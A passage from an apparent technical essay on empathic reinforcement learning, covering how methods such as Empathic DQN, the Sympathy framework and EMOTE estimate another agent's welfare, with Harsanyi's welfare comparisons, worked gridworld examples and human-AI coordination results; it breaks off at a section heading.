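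Tapper questions whether it is useful to consider our own wishes when working out what another person needs. He argues that if we can see what they need by looking at their situation, our own case is just one more case to consult. For a robot, starting from its own case has some use because its experience contains information about the world as well as about its own rewards. The staircase is equally steep for the robot and the cat, so a network trained on the cat's rewards could reuse what the robot has learned about falling.

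### Harsanyi's comparisons of welfare

Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, requires a similar act of imagination. He models a moral judgement as the choice a person would make if they had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. A rational person would then maximize the average utility of everyone involved. With two agents, each agent's utility gets half the weight, as in Empathic DQN at β = 0.5.

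For Harsanyi, the chooser must also ask what they would prefer in another person's position if they had that person's tastes, education, cultural values and psychological make-up. Someone who hates seafood fails to do this, in his example, if they use their own dislike to judge how much a devoted fish eater enjoys fish. He writes that sensible people will seldom make such an obvious mistake. Empathic DQN makes it whenever tastes differ, because it judges the other agent's situation using only the robot's own rewards.

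In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi writes a person's utility as V(A, R). Here A is the person's position, meaning the resources and circumstances available to them, and R stands for the personal characteristics that determine what they get out of it. The other agent's welfare is therefore

V(A_other, R_other)

while Empathic DQN estimates

V(A_other, R_self)

The two would be equal if everyone had the same utility function. Harsanyi rejects that assumption because people differ in how much satisfaction they get from the same resources.

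Even a person who allows for every known difference needs a further assumption, which Harsanyi calls the similarity postulate. It holds that once we have allowed for differences in taste, education and so on, other people's basic reactions are much the same as ours. Nobody can test this directly, because nobody has access to another person's feelings. Harsanyi defends it by pointing to how similar human beings are, but this argument gives much less support to a comparison between a robot and a cat.

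*Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* criticizes Harsanyi's reliance on empathy. One objection is that a person may prefer one life to another for reasons unrelated to well-being, such as moral reasons, and such a preference isn't evidence of which life is better for the person living it. The objection seems even stronger for robots, because designers choose rewards to get work done. A robot may earn a reward of 10 for plugging itself in because its owner wants it charged by morning. That reward reflects the owner's priorities, and there is no reason to expect it to measure how good the charging spot is for a cat, or even for the robot.

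### Sharing only some kinds of reward

Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm does not address which rewards to project onto which agents. They expect severe physical stress to be bad for many kinds of agent, whereas two people may disagree about whether a food is delicious or disgusting. They suggest that the reward signal could indicate its kind, such as physical harm or progress on a task. Alternatively, the agent could learn to split its reward into parts.

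They did not build either version, but a simple one would train a separate self-centred network for each kind of reward and use only the physical-harm network for the surrogate value. At the top of the stairs, the result would be −6 instead of 4, so the robot would put the cat somewhere else. In the original choice between charger and food, the surrogate value would be 0 for both. The robot would be indifferent, which is better than being wrong, but it would still have no reason to feed the cat.

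Harsanyi's view of when comparisons are reliable supports drawing the line roughly here. He thinks economists and philosophers have exaggerated the difficulty of comparing what people get from "the ordinary pleasures and calamities of human life". But comparisons may become impossible with more unusual tastes, as when admirers of esoteric abstract art claim an enjoyment that an observer can't share.

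However, this filter also removes correct projections. In the battery experiment, the human values batteries as the robot does, but collecting one is not a physical harm. A robot that shared only harm would give no weight to the human's batteries and would hoard batteries like an ordinary DQN. To avoid this, the designer would have to specify that robots project the value of batteries onto humans but not cats, and water damage onto other robots but not ducks. With enough entries, this would become the kind of list the method was supposed to replace.

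The harm network would also have to estimate the harm from the actions the robot normally takes, including the risks it accepts in order to charge. Q-learning instead calculates values as if the robot will always take the best next action, which is the safest one when only harm counts. A robot at the top of the stairs can back away, so Q-learning would give that place a value close to 0 instead of −6. This would underestimate the danger to any agent that has a reason to stay there.

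### Counting only negative rewards

Under the silver rule, which forbids treating others in ways one would not want to be treated, the robot would project only its negative rewards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* gives a reason to expect more agreement about these. It argues that any society has a general moral consensus on what counts as harm, so people can follow the silver rule without knowing much about individual tastes.

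But a reward's sign depends partly on how the designer wrote the task. If the robot earns 10 for docking, the silver rule ignores the charger and the robot is indifferent about where to leave the cat. Suppose another designer gives the robot the same task by taking away 1 point for every move until it docks. All the rewards are now negative, so all of them count. A place at the charger is worth 0, and a food bowl five moves away is worth

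−(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66) ≈ −4.1

The robot again prefers to leave the cat at the charger. Such step penalties are common, and both Craft World and the vat gridworlds use them.

Tapper reports that Gensler makes a similar argument about the rules themselves. Gensler sees no valid distinction between the positive and negative versions of the golden rule, because one can rephrase any positive statement as a negative one. For an agent with numerical rewards, labelling each reward by what it represents would be safer than relying on its sign.

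Even something that really harms one agent may be harmless to another. Water damage is a negative reward for the robot, so under the silver rule it would still keep the duck away from the pond. It would also overlook harms that it can't suffer itself, such as hunger.

### Letting the other agent signal harm

Bussmann and colleagues also suggest that the other agent could signal when it has incurred a large negative reward. They think some such feedback is probably necessary to go beyond a literal golden rule, and note that people often learn from cases where their empathy fails. For example, if a cat yowls when the robot steps on its tail, the program could subtract a penalty from the empathic target for that time step. The empathic network would then learn to avoid actions that lead to yowls, even if tails don't affect the self-centred network's value estimates.

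The signal would arrive on the step when the harm occurs, so it could also supply some of the immediate reward that the empathic target leaves out, including the penalty for a brief injury with no lasting effect.

But the signal would do little for the cat at the charger. The cat only misses a benefit there, getting 0 rather than a large negative reward, so it might never complain. The robot also has to cause a harm at least once before it can learn to avoid it, which is acceptable for a sore tail but not for a fatal injury. And the designer must decide how many points a yowl is worth, which brings back the problem of a common unit. A person who noticed that complaints changed the robot's behaviour might exaggerate them, and the robot would then give that person more weight than the designer intended.

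### Acting on the other agent's own wishes

The platinum rule is "Do unto others as they would have you do unto them." Bussmann and colleagues write that it may often be useful or necessary, and give the example of the robot and the plug. Following the rule might require combining Empathic DQN with methods that learn someone else's rewards, such as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers them from behaviour.

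The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the best way to treat people as they wish is to ask them what they want. If that isn't possible, it recommends predicting their wishes from what they have liked in the past rather than putting oneself in their place. A robot can't ask a cat, but it could record whether the cat walks to the food or the charger. Senadeera and colleagues base their methods on such observations.

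Suppose the program takes a weighted average of the surrogate value and a value learned correctly from the cat's behaviour. If the surrogate has weight *w*, the estimate is 10*w* at the charger and 10(1 − *w*) at the food bowl, so the robot chooses correctly only if *w* is below 0.5. The program must therefore rely less on projection as evidence accumulates.

An agent's observed wishes can also differ from what is good for it. Harsanyi holds that a person's own preferences ultimately determine what is good for them, but he distinguishes manifest preferences, which their behaviour reveals, from true preferences. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. A cat that drinks sweet-tasting antifreeze has a manifest preference for it, but a robot that fetched more would harm the cat. Harsanyi also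 excludes antisocial preferences from his measure of social utility. Without a similar exclusion, a robot following the platinum rule would help a cat that wanted to hurt another cat.

Behaviour also reveals little about the scale of the cat's rewards. If they were all three times as large, its best actions would be the same, so watching it cannot determine *k*. But watching it can show how strongly the cat wants one thing compared with another, because an agent will usually accept greater risks for what it wants more. Harsanyi, for example, infers that someone who risked their life to get a university education must value it highly.

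Projection could supply the missing unit. Suppose a fall is as bad for the cat as for the robot, at −6, and the cat will accept at most a 50% chance of falling to reach its food. The food is then worth about 3 on the robot's scale. This calculation uses the robot's experience only for the fall, where the two agents are most likely to be alike, and takes everything else from the cat's behaviour. The estimate would still be wrong if the cat did not understand the risk.

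## When the other agent has different abilities

Tong and colleagues use an agent's own Q-values to value another agent's state. They assume that agents in a shared environment can expect similar outcomes, even if their tasks differ. This assumption fails when the agents' abilities differ, because an agent that is weaker, clumsier or more fragile, or that sees less, can fare differently in the same place even if it wants the same things.

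The direction of the error is usually predictable. The surrogate value is the value of the best course of action available to the learning agent, and removing options cannot raise that value. If everyone else behaves the same way, the estimate is therefore too low for a more able agent and too high for a less able one, which will tend to look as if it is doing fine when it needs help.

### Available actions

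Suppose a household robot with an arm shares a flat with a vacuum robot without one. Both earn 10 for reaching a charger in the hall, and γ is 0.9. The vacuum is in a bedroom with the door closed, and the charger is just outside. In the swapped state, the household robot could open the door on its first move and dock on its second, so the surrogate value is 9. The vacuum cannot open the door, so the true value is 0. If the door were open, either robot could dock on its first move, so both values would be 10.

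Opening the door therefore looks like an improvement from 9 to 10, when it is really one from 0 to 10. At β = 0.5, the robot would give up at most 0.9 points of its own reward to open the door, although the vacuum's true situation would justify giving up to 9.

The earlier example of the cat in the cupboard avoided this error by valuing the closed cupboard at 0, which is right only if the robot could not let itself out either. The same assumption holds for the vats in the gridworlds of Tong and colleagues. If the robot could smash a vat from the inside, it would judge a trapped human to be almost free.

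*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) represents a missing ability as an action that stays on the agent's list but leaves the state unchanged. The paper prefers this to deleting the action because an agent may be able to do something in one place but not in another. If the vacuum's door-opening action has no effect, nothing it does will get it out of the bedroom. The value of being there must then satisfy V = 0 + 0.9V, so V = 0. The self-centred network cannot produce this value because it learned about doors with a working arm.

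They also tested the assumption that a partner can do everything. In a simulated flat, a robot planned a series of tidying tasks without knowing which of 20 possible abilities its partner had. One partner could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom. When the robot estimated this partner's limits from completed tasks, the share of actions the partner had to correct fell from about 75% to below 5% over five tasks. A baseline robot always assumed that its partner was fully able, and its plans matched the partner's less well.

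The opposite error occurs when the other agent can do more. A robot that cannot pass a stair gate would assume that a cat behind the gate is trapped, and might interrupt its own work to free it, even though the cat could jump over. Some later methods exclude such cases. Senadeera and colleagues, for example, intend EMOTE for agents that have the same actions and are similar enough to each other.

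### Skill

Even if both agents can take the same actions, they may not use them equally well. The surrogate value is calculated as if the other agent will make the learning agent's best move now and at every later step.

Suppose a charger worth 10 is five moves away along a narrow ledge, and future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per move. A sure-footed robot docks on the fifth move, so the start of the ledge is worth 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56 to it. A clumsy robot has a one-in-ten chance on each move of stepping sideways and falling off, after which it earns nothing. Its chance of crossing is 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so the start of the ledge is worth only 3.87 to it.

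A second, safe route takes nine moves, so its start is worth 0.9⁸ × 10 = 4.30 to both robots. If the sure-footed robot can put the clumsy one down at the start of either route, it will choose the ledge, because 6.56 is more than 4.30, even though the clumsy robot would be better off on the safe route. If the clumsy robot does the carrying, it makes the opposite mistake and puts the sure-footed robot on the longer, safe route.

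Replacing the maximum with an average over the clumsy robot's moves would correct only part of the error. The robot steps forward nine times in ten, so the average is 0.9 × 6.56 = 5.90. This is still more than 4.30, because the Q-value of stepping forward assumes perfect footing for the rest of the crossing. A correct estimate needs a value function based on how the clumsy robot moves throughout the crossing.

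### Vulnerability

A fall may well be bad for most agents with bodies, as Bussmann and colleagues suggest, but the robot also has to estimate how bad.

Suppose a robot and a person each earn 1 for every step they can work, so with a discount factor of 0.9, an undisturbed future is worth 10 to either. If the robot falls off a low platform, it spends two steps getting up and then carries on, so its future is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The same fall injures the person so badly that they cannot work again, so their future is worth 0. Because the robot values the person's situation as if it were its own, it estimates that pushing the person off would lower that value by 1.9, when the true drop is 10.

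If the push gains the robot 2 points, then by the threshold formula from the cat example, a robot with the correct values refrains at any β below 9 / (9 + 2) = 0.82. With its own estimate of the fall, it refrains only below 1.71 / (1.71 + 2) = 0.46, so a robot with β = 0.5 pushes the person off. The estimate is even worse if the state does not record injuries, because the robot then sees a person at the foot of the platform, values that place at 10, and has no reason to refrain.

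Projecting only physical harm, as discussed in the previous section, would not solve this problem, because the robot would still judge the size of the harm by how badly it would be harmed itself. Adjusting β would not solve it either, because a person may be more fragile than the robot in a fall but much less fragile in the rain. A β that corrects for falls would then make the robot even more overprotective about rain.

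### Perception and knowledge

Suppose an unlit corridor has a hole in its floor. The robot can detect the hole with its depth sensor and step around it, so it values the place beside the hole at 10. A person who cannot see the hole is equally likely to step into it or turn away, so the place is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to them. Because the robot already uses its own value of 10 for the person, it gets no credit for covering the hole or warning them.

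Removing the hole from the network's input, to match what the person sees, would help the robot predict what the person will do. Chen, Fong and Soh filtered out cars that a driver could not see in fog for this reason. But in an estimate of the person's welfare, it would only replace one error with another, because the input would show bare floor and the network would again give a value of 10.

The program has to predict the person's action from what the person can see, then evaluate the consequences in the actual corridor, including the hole. It also has to account for what the person knows. If the robot has learned that a stair is loose, it will avoid the stair in its imagined future, but a visitor will not know to avoid it.

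A robot with poorer senses than the other agent makes the reverse error. If its camera fails in the dark, it learns that dark rooms lead to collisions, so it underestimates their value to a cat that can see in them.

### Who stands opposite

Changing places gives each agent a new neighbour as well as a new location. The designer wants to know what the situation is worth to

a cat beside a robot

but the self-centred network calculates what it is worth to

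a robot beside a cat.

The cat experiment partly hid this difference because its collision rule allowed either agent to harm the other. A real cat can hardly damage a cleaning robot, so the robot would learn that standing next to a cat is safe. The surrogate value would then be close to 10 even if the cat were lying in front of the robot's wheels. The robot's only reason to keep its distance would be the value the program assigns once the cat has been hurt.

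A neighbour heading for a goal also endangers different places from one that wanders. Suppose that an agent is harmed whenever another moves into its cell, and that a robot is driving to its dock. If the robot continues, a cat directly ahead of it will be hit and a cat directly behind it will be safe, so their places are worth 0 and 10 respectively. In both swapped states, the robot has a wandering cat next to it, so the surrogate value is 8, as in the earlier example, and does not reflect the robot's own route.

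In the battery experiment, the robot learns the value of batteries while acting alongside a human who moves at random and rarely competes for them. If four batteries lie nearby and the human has none, the robot might expect to collect all four in the human's place, for a total reward of 3.4 before discounting. But the human has to compete with the robot, which collects batteries efficiently. If the robot gets to two of them first, the human can earn at most 1.9. The robot's estimate is too high partly because the human is less skilled, and partly because the robot has never had to compete with another robot.

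A designer could train the robot alongside a copy of itself so that it learns how dangerous a robot is to a neighbour. However, its estimate would still be for a robot in the cat's place, with a robot's speed and strength.

### Agents trained with copies of themselves

Researchers in human-AI coordination have studied what happens when agents train with copies of themselves and then work with people. Their experiments test assumptions about a partner's behaviour, which are relevant here because the surrogate value also assumes that the other agent will act as the learning agent would. The experiments do not test empathic value estimates, because the partners share one reward and no agent calculates what the situation is worth to the other.

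In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked with five kitchen layouts. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Each delivery earns a shared reward of 20. One agent trained with a copy of itself (self-play), another within a small population of agents, and a third with a model that imitated recorded human play.

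The self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves and much worse when paired with a separate model of human play. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two in three layouts and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two.

Agent type had a statistically significant effect on reward (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), and the agent trained with the human model earned more reward than the self-play agent (p = 0.01). This analysis left out 41 games that were incomplete or in which people did not try to cooperate. With those games included, the difference from self-play was just short of significant (p = 0.06). The effect was weaker than in simulation, perhaps because real people learned to work around the agents' habits.

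Some of those habits show how an agent can go wrong by expecting a partner like itself. In one layout, the self-play agent used only one of two pots and waited for the human to deliver soup from it while the human was filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it expected its partner to go round in one direction and kept colliding with people until they gave way. A separate planning agent did badly with the human model largely because it expected optimal movement, but human play was much slower.

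Carroll and colleagues explain why such errors matter more in cooperation than in competition. In their competitive example, the agent expects 3 points against a perfect opponent but gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, it chooses a move that would earn 8 with a perfect partner but gets 1 when the partner makes a mistake. An agent that overestimates its partner's skill therefore relies on help the partner may not give.

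### Newer findings

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged another possible explanation, that self-play agents had seen too few situations. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OvercookedV2* by training ten agents separately and then pairing them with one another. They trained a second group by starting self-play from situations that had arisen when different agents played together. No agent trained with a different partner. The table shows the average scores in the three layouts where ordinary self-play had a large gap.

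| Layout | Ordinary self-play: with itself | Ordinary self-play: with others | Varied starts: with itself | Varied starts: with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Much of the failure therefore came from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible ways of playing. All these partners were artificial, so the result does not show how much of the difficulty with people has the same cause. It does suggest that a surrogate value may be poor because the swapped state is unfamiliar to the network, because it misrepresents the other agent's abilities, or both, and that these causes are hard to tell apart.

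Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained self-play agents in a huge variety of generated kitchens, then tested the agents with 80 people, 40 in each of two difficult layouts the agents had never seen. The agents scored higher than a population-trained agent that had practised in those layouts, but lower than E3T, a specialized method that adds randomness to the partner's moves during training. People still rated the self-play agents better partners than E3T, and the self-play agents collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues conclude that self-play can be enough for cooperation with new partners if the training environments vary widely.

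More recent work suggests that varied partners still help. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners, including partners saved early in training, when they were still unskilled. In games with 73 people, their agent scored higher than all the methods they compared it with, including that of Jha and colleagues. In a simpler game where two agents had to meet at the same goal, self-play across many environments scored only about half as much as their method when both the partner and the environment were unfamiliar.

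Other studies also found benefits from preparing agents for less skilled partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that training with varied, suboptimal partners helped in games with 40 people, although agents generally scored lower with people than with other artificial agents. In *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), an agent that adapted to its partner's skill and style was paired with people and earned 22% to 47% more joint reward than HiPT, an earlier method.

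Knowing a partner's abilities is not enough to predict its actions. Tisnikar and colleagues also tested their method in Overcooked, with simulated partners that had limited abilities, such as being unable to handle vegetables. When the robot estimated these limits, it assigned fewer impossible actions. But for two of the three types of partner, the estimates hardly changed how often the partner had to correct the robot, because the same abilities allowed several equally good plans. When 15 people played under similar restrictions, their games often differed substantially from the planner's. This also makes it hard to estimate another agent's welfare, which depends on which of the available plans that agent follows.

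## Correcting the estimate by watching the other agent

A cat that walks past the charger every evening to reach its food bowl gives good evidence of what it wants. Empathic DQN does not use this evidence, so the robot keeps valuing the charger at 10 and the bowl at 0 on the cat's behalf. Several later methods learn from the other agent's choices, but differ in how much of the learning agent's own experience they keep. Self-Other Modeling keeps the agent's whole network and infers only the other agent's goal. The Sympathy framework drops self-substitution and infers the other agent's rewards from its behaviour alone. EMOTE uses the agent's own value network, but first translates the other agent's view into a form the network can evaluate.

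### Inferring the other agent's goal

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed an agent that works out which goal would have led it to act as the other agent did. Its network takes the state, the agent's own goal and its current guess of the other agent's goal. The network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. To model the other agent, the program runs the same network with the two goals exchanged and the other agent marked as the one acting. Each time the other agent moves, the program does the following:

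1. Calculate how probable that move was under the current guess of the goal.
2. Use backpropagation to find the change in the guess that would make the move more probable. Backpropagation normally adjusts a network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and only the goal input changes.
3. Repeat this, usually ten times, and use the most likely goal when choosing the learning agent's next action.

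Suppose the robot has trained on some episodes with the charger as its goal and on others with the food bowl. In a certain state, its network assigns a step toward the bowl a probability of 0.8 if the goal is food and 0.1 if the goal is the charger. If the cat takes that step, the robot's guess about the cat's goal shifts toward food. Given food as the goal, the network could also correctly estimate the bowl's value to the cat, although Raileanu and colleagues use the inferred goal only to help the learning agent earn more reward.

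In one game, two agents collect coins of three colours. Each agent has an assigned colour that its partner doesn't know. Both gain from coins in either assigned colour and lose from coins in the third. Agents that inferred their partner's goal took clearly more coins of their partner's colour than of the third colour, while the comparison agents took about equal numbers of each. Two of the comparison methods predicted the partner's next move correctly about half the time, but their agents did not learn which coins to leave. Across three games, the inferred goal was right, and stayed right until the end, in roughly 60% to 80% of episodes.

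The learning agent can recognize a goal in another agent only if it has trained on that goal itself. In a game where one agent holds a door open for the other, agents had to learn both roles before they could use their own network to model their partner, and goal inference helped less there. The method also gives no weight to the other agent's welfare. In a competitive game over scarce ingredients, agents that inferred their opponent's recipe won about 75% to 80% of the time against agents that did not.

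### Learning the other agent's rewards from scratch

A robot that has never pursued food needs another way to learn that the cat wants it. The Sympathy framework of Senadeera and colleagues trains a separate network, Q_other, on the other agent's moves. A softmax function turns the network's outputs into action probabilities:

P(a) = exp(Q_other(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q_other(s, a′))

Training raises the probability of the action the other agent actually took. The program then treats the outputs as Q-values and rearranges the Bellman equation to recover the reward:

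r_other = Q_other(s, a) − γ max Q_other(s′, a′)

In the docking example, moving ahead was worth 9 from two squares away and 10 from one square away. The reward for the first move was therefore 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. The second move ended the task, so its reward was the full 10.

The program fits these step-by-step rewards to a short list of events, such as eating a pellet or opening a door, and gives each kind of event one number. It then multiplies all the numbers by a constant so that their absolute values add up to the same total as the learning agent's own. This common scale is a convention, because the scale of an agent's rewards cannot be inferred from its behaviour alone.

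The learning agent trains on the weighted sum

R_symp = β R + (1 − β) R_other

where R_other is the scaled reward. Unlike the target in Empathic DQN, this sum includes what the other agent earns on the current step. The network that learns from it also uses its own estimates of future value, which avoids the one-step limit.

### A weight that depends on the situation

In Empathic DQN, β stays the same throughout training. In the Sympathy framework, it depends on which agent would be better off after the action:

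β = sigmoid(c × ρ)

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into 0.5. To get ρ, the program subtracts the learning agent's value in the next state from the other agent's, then divides the result by the largest absolute difference among the states the learning agent could have reached instead. If the other agent would be much better off than the learning agent, ρ is near 1 and the learning agent gives more weight to itself. If the other agent would be much worse off, ρ is near −1 and the weight shifts toward the other agent. The designer sets how strongly β reacts to ρ by choosing *c*. Senadeera and colleagues recommend *c* = 1, which should keep β between 0.27 and 0.73.

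They tested this in Pacman, where Pacman is the learning agent and the other agent is a ghost that chases it most of the time. Pacman earns 10 for each pellet and loses 500 if the ghost catches it. After eating a power pellet, it can earn 50 by harming the ghost, which sends the ghost back to its start. In the smallest of three layouts, β averaged 0.27 for actions that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for actions that got Pacman killed.

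The second value is higher than the formula should allow. Senadeera and colleagues note that ρ stays between −1 and 1 only if the network that predicts the possible next states is well trained. That network had probably failed to predict how bad getting caught would be, which made the divisor too small.

The ghost's inferred reward was −290 when Pacman harmed it and +28 when it killed Pacman. Harming the ghost was therefore worth about 0.27 × 50 − 0.73 × 290 = −198 to the sympathetic Pacman, compared with −120 at a constant β of 0.5. Getting killed was worth about −426, compared with −236 at a constant 0.5. The framework counts the ghost's reward for killing, an antisocial preference of the kind Harsanyi would exclude from the sum, but the high β in this case gives it little influence.

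The sympathetic Pacman harmed the ghost less often than a selfish one and also won more games. Senadeera and colleagues suspect its task was simpler, because it could keep away from the ghost whether or not it had eaten a power pellet. Some constant values of β also worked well, but others did not, and a designer would have to find a good one by trial. The designer still has to choose *c*, and in the door games described next, higher values made the learning agent open the door more often but win less.

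### When helping looks harmful

In these games, each agent collects pellets of its own colour, and only the learning agent can open a door. The other agent is locked behind the door in the first layout, and one of its pellets is behind the door in the second. Opening the door helps the other agent in both layouts, but the inferred reward for opening it was +10.8 in the first and −2.3 in the second.

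Senadeera and colleagues attribute the difference to a delayed benefit in the second layout, where the other agent may be far from the door when it opens. The method had inferred a positive reward for the other agent's pellets, so the learning agent still opened the door there, though somewhat less often.

The rearranged Bellman equation suggests two further reasons why the sign is unreliable. First, it can turn good luck into a penalty. Suppose the other agent's position is worth 10 once the door is open, the door opens with probability 0.1 on each step, and there are no other rewards. With γ = 0.9, the position behind the closed door is worth 4.74. On the step when the door opens, the equation gives

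4.74 − 0.9 × 10 = −4.26

The true reward for that step is 0. The result is negative because the Q-value already included the average chance of the door opening, and the actual outcome was better than average.

Second, the softmax depends only on the differences between Q-values within a state. If training made every Q-value 5 points higher whenever the door was open, the network would predict the same actions, but the inferred reward for opening the door would be 4.5 points lower. Observing the other agent's actions cannot rule this out. The same ambiguity affects β, because β depends on how the level of Q_other compares with the learning agent's own values.

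### How EMOTE translates the other agent's view

Senadeera (2022), in *Empathetic Reinforcement Learning Agents*, calls the framework above sympathy because it only identifies the other agent's goals. She uses "empathy" to mean that the observer also relates those goals to its own. One idea in her research plan was to separate rewards that both agents share, such as the penalty for being harmed, from rewards specific to each agent's task. EMOTE instead looks for something in the learning agent's experience that plays the same role as what the other agent wants.

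Senadeera and colleagues illustrate this with someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice, but can understand another person's enjoyment of liquorice by imagining that it is chocolate. In their agent example, Agent 1 wants green pellets and Agent 2 wants red ones. A red pellet lies to the left of Agent 2 and a green one lies below it, so Agent 2 moves left. Agent 1's network would choose "down" in that position. If the two pellets swap colours, the network chooses "left", as Agent 2 did, and its Q-value for that move estimates the move's value to Agent 2.

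A second neural network, the imagination network, learns to make such changes. It takes the other agent's view, s_i, and outputs a translated view, s_e, which goes into a copy of the learning agent's value network. Training changes only the imagination network and minimizes a loss with two parts:

L = (1 − δ) × CE + δ × |s_i − s_e|

CE is the cross-entropy between the other agent's actual move and the softmax of the learning agent's Q-values in the translated view. It is small when the value network gives that move a high probability. The other part adds up the differences between the original and translated views. The designer chooses δ (delta), between 0 and 1, to balance the two parts.

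In the pellet example, suppose Agent 1's network values "down" at 5 and "left" at 2, and ignore the other moves. It then gives "left" a probability of 0.05, for a cross-entropy of 3.05. Exchanging the colours reverses the values and lowers the cross-entropy to 0.05. If the exchange changes the input by a total of 2, the losses are:

| δ | Loss if the view stays the same | Loss if the colours change places |
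|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.52 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 1.80 |

Training favours the exchange at δ = 0.5 but leaves the view unchanged at δ = 0.9. The value of δ at which this switches depends on how the program encodes the view. Senadeera and colleagues found that high values worked well in practice because they kept walls and floors recognizable.

The program uses the Q-values of the translated view as the other agent's and infers that agent's rewards with the same rearranged Bellman equation. For the cat, the imagination network would have to draw a charger where the food bowl is. The robot's own network would then assign the bowl a value of 10, which is correct in that example.

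### Results in the test games

The version of the paper presented at the 2024 IJCAI conference tests EMOTE inside the Sympathy framework, where it replaces the network that models the other agent. Two of the games are assistive. They use the same door layouts as before, but the learning agent now opens the door by stepping on a button in front of it.

In Adversarial 1, both agents collect pellets. If the other agent harms the learning agent, the learning agent loses 50 points and the game ends. Pressing a button reverses their roles for a limited time, during which the learning agent earns 10 points for harming the other agent. Adversarial 2 has the same rules, but the other agent only hunts instead of also collecting pellets.

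Senadeera and colleagues tested two forms of EMOTE, one that translates the view cell by cell and one that translates it as a whole image. They also tested a hand-coded translation that swaps the pellet colours and hides the button. The table gives the share of episodes in which each event occurred. A win means the learning agent collected all its pellets.

| Agent | Adversarial 1: harm | Adversarial 1: win | Adversarial 2: harm | Adversarial 2: win | Assistive 1: door opened | Assistive 2: door opened |
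|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.50 ± 0.15 | 0.46 ± 0.15 | 0.29 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.13 | 0.44 ± 0.15 | 0.09 ± 0.07 |
| Sympathy | 0.45 ± 0.15 | 0.26 ± 0.13 | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.31 ± 0.14 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.17 ± 0.10 |
| EMOTE, by cell | 0.24 ± 0.12 | 0.40 ± 0.15 | 0.10 ± 0.08 | 0.44 ± 0.15 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.40 ± 0.15 |
| EMOTE, whole image | 0.17 ± 0.10 | 0.41 ± 0.15 | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.47 ± 0.15 | 0.83 ± 0.11 | 0.38 ± 0.15 |
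| Hand-coded | 0.10 ± 0.07 | 0.34 ± 0.14 | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 0.33 ± 0.14 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.19 ± 0.11 |

The clearest improvement is in Adversarial 1, where the older Sympathy method hardly reduced harm. Sympathy had failed to infer that being harmed carries a penalty for the other agent, while both forms of EMOTE inferred a strong one. The intervals are wide, and the main text doesn't define them. The interval for the whole-image form, 0.07 to 0.27, lies below those of the selfish and Sympathy agents, but the interval for the cell-by-cell form, 0.12 to 0.36, overlaps both slightly.

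Both forms of EMOTE won nearly as often as the selfish agent in Adversarial 1, so dying sooner cannot alone explain why they harmed less. In Adversarial 2, they won much less often than the selfish agent, and their harm rates were no better than Sympathy's. Sparing an agent that only hunts makes winning harder, and some of the low harm rates may come from episodes that ended before the learning agent could do harm.

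Helping did not reduce the win rate in the assistive games, where all the considerate agents won at least 92% of episodes. But pressing the button carries the same 1-point penalty as an ordinary step, so the learning agent loses only the time any detour takes. That may explain why even the selfish agent opened the door in 44% of episodes in the first layout. In the second layout, EMOTE opened it about twice as often as the Sympathy method, but still in fewer than half of the episodes.

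EMOTE was also tested against three established IRL methods in a game where the learning agent shared a room with two others and could step on their pellets while hurrying to its own. A selfish agent used up an average of 2.38 of one agent's pellets and 1.66 of the other's. EMOTE reduced these averages to 1.88 and 1.25 in its cell-by-cell form and to 1.75 and 1.08 in its whole-image form. Relative Entropy, one of the IRL methods, averaged 1.90 and 1.26, almost the same as the cell-by-cell form, and won just as often. EMOTE's advantage over ordinary IRL in this game was therefore small at best.

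### What the translations look like

A designer can inspect EMOTE's translated views to see how the learning agent interprets the other agent's behaviour. The imagination network usually recoloured the other agent's pellets to look like the learning agent's own, and replaced the learning agent's pellets with bare floor. This matches the games, where the other agent seeks its own pellets and ignores the rest.

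The translation also covered a number in the state that doesn't appear in the picture. In the adversarial games, this number is 0 when the other agent can do harm and 1 when the learning agent can. In Adversarial 1, the imagination network changed 0 to an average of 0.76 and 1 to an average of 0.24. Nobody had coded this exchange of roles. The network had learned that an agent with the power to harm behaves as the learning agent does when it has that power.

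Some translations were wrong. In the second assistive game, the network sometimes turned the button into one of the learning agent's pellets. The other agent often walked toward the door to reach the pellet behind it, and the button was in front of the door, so its movements made the button look desirable. Ordinary IRL can make the same mistake, but a designer would find it harder to spot in a list of inferred rewards than in a translation.

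### Allowing for an ability the other agent lacks

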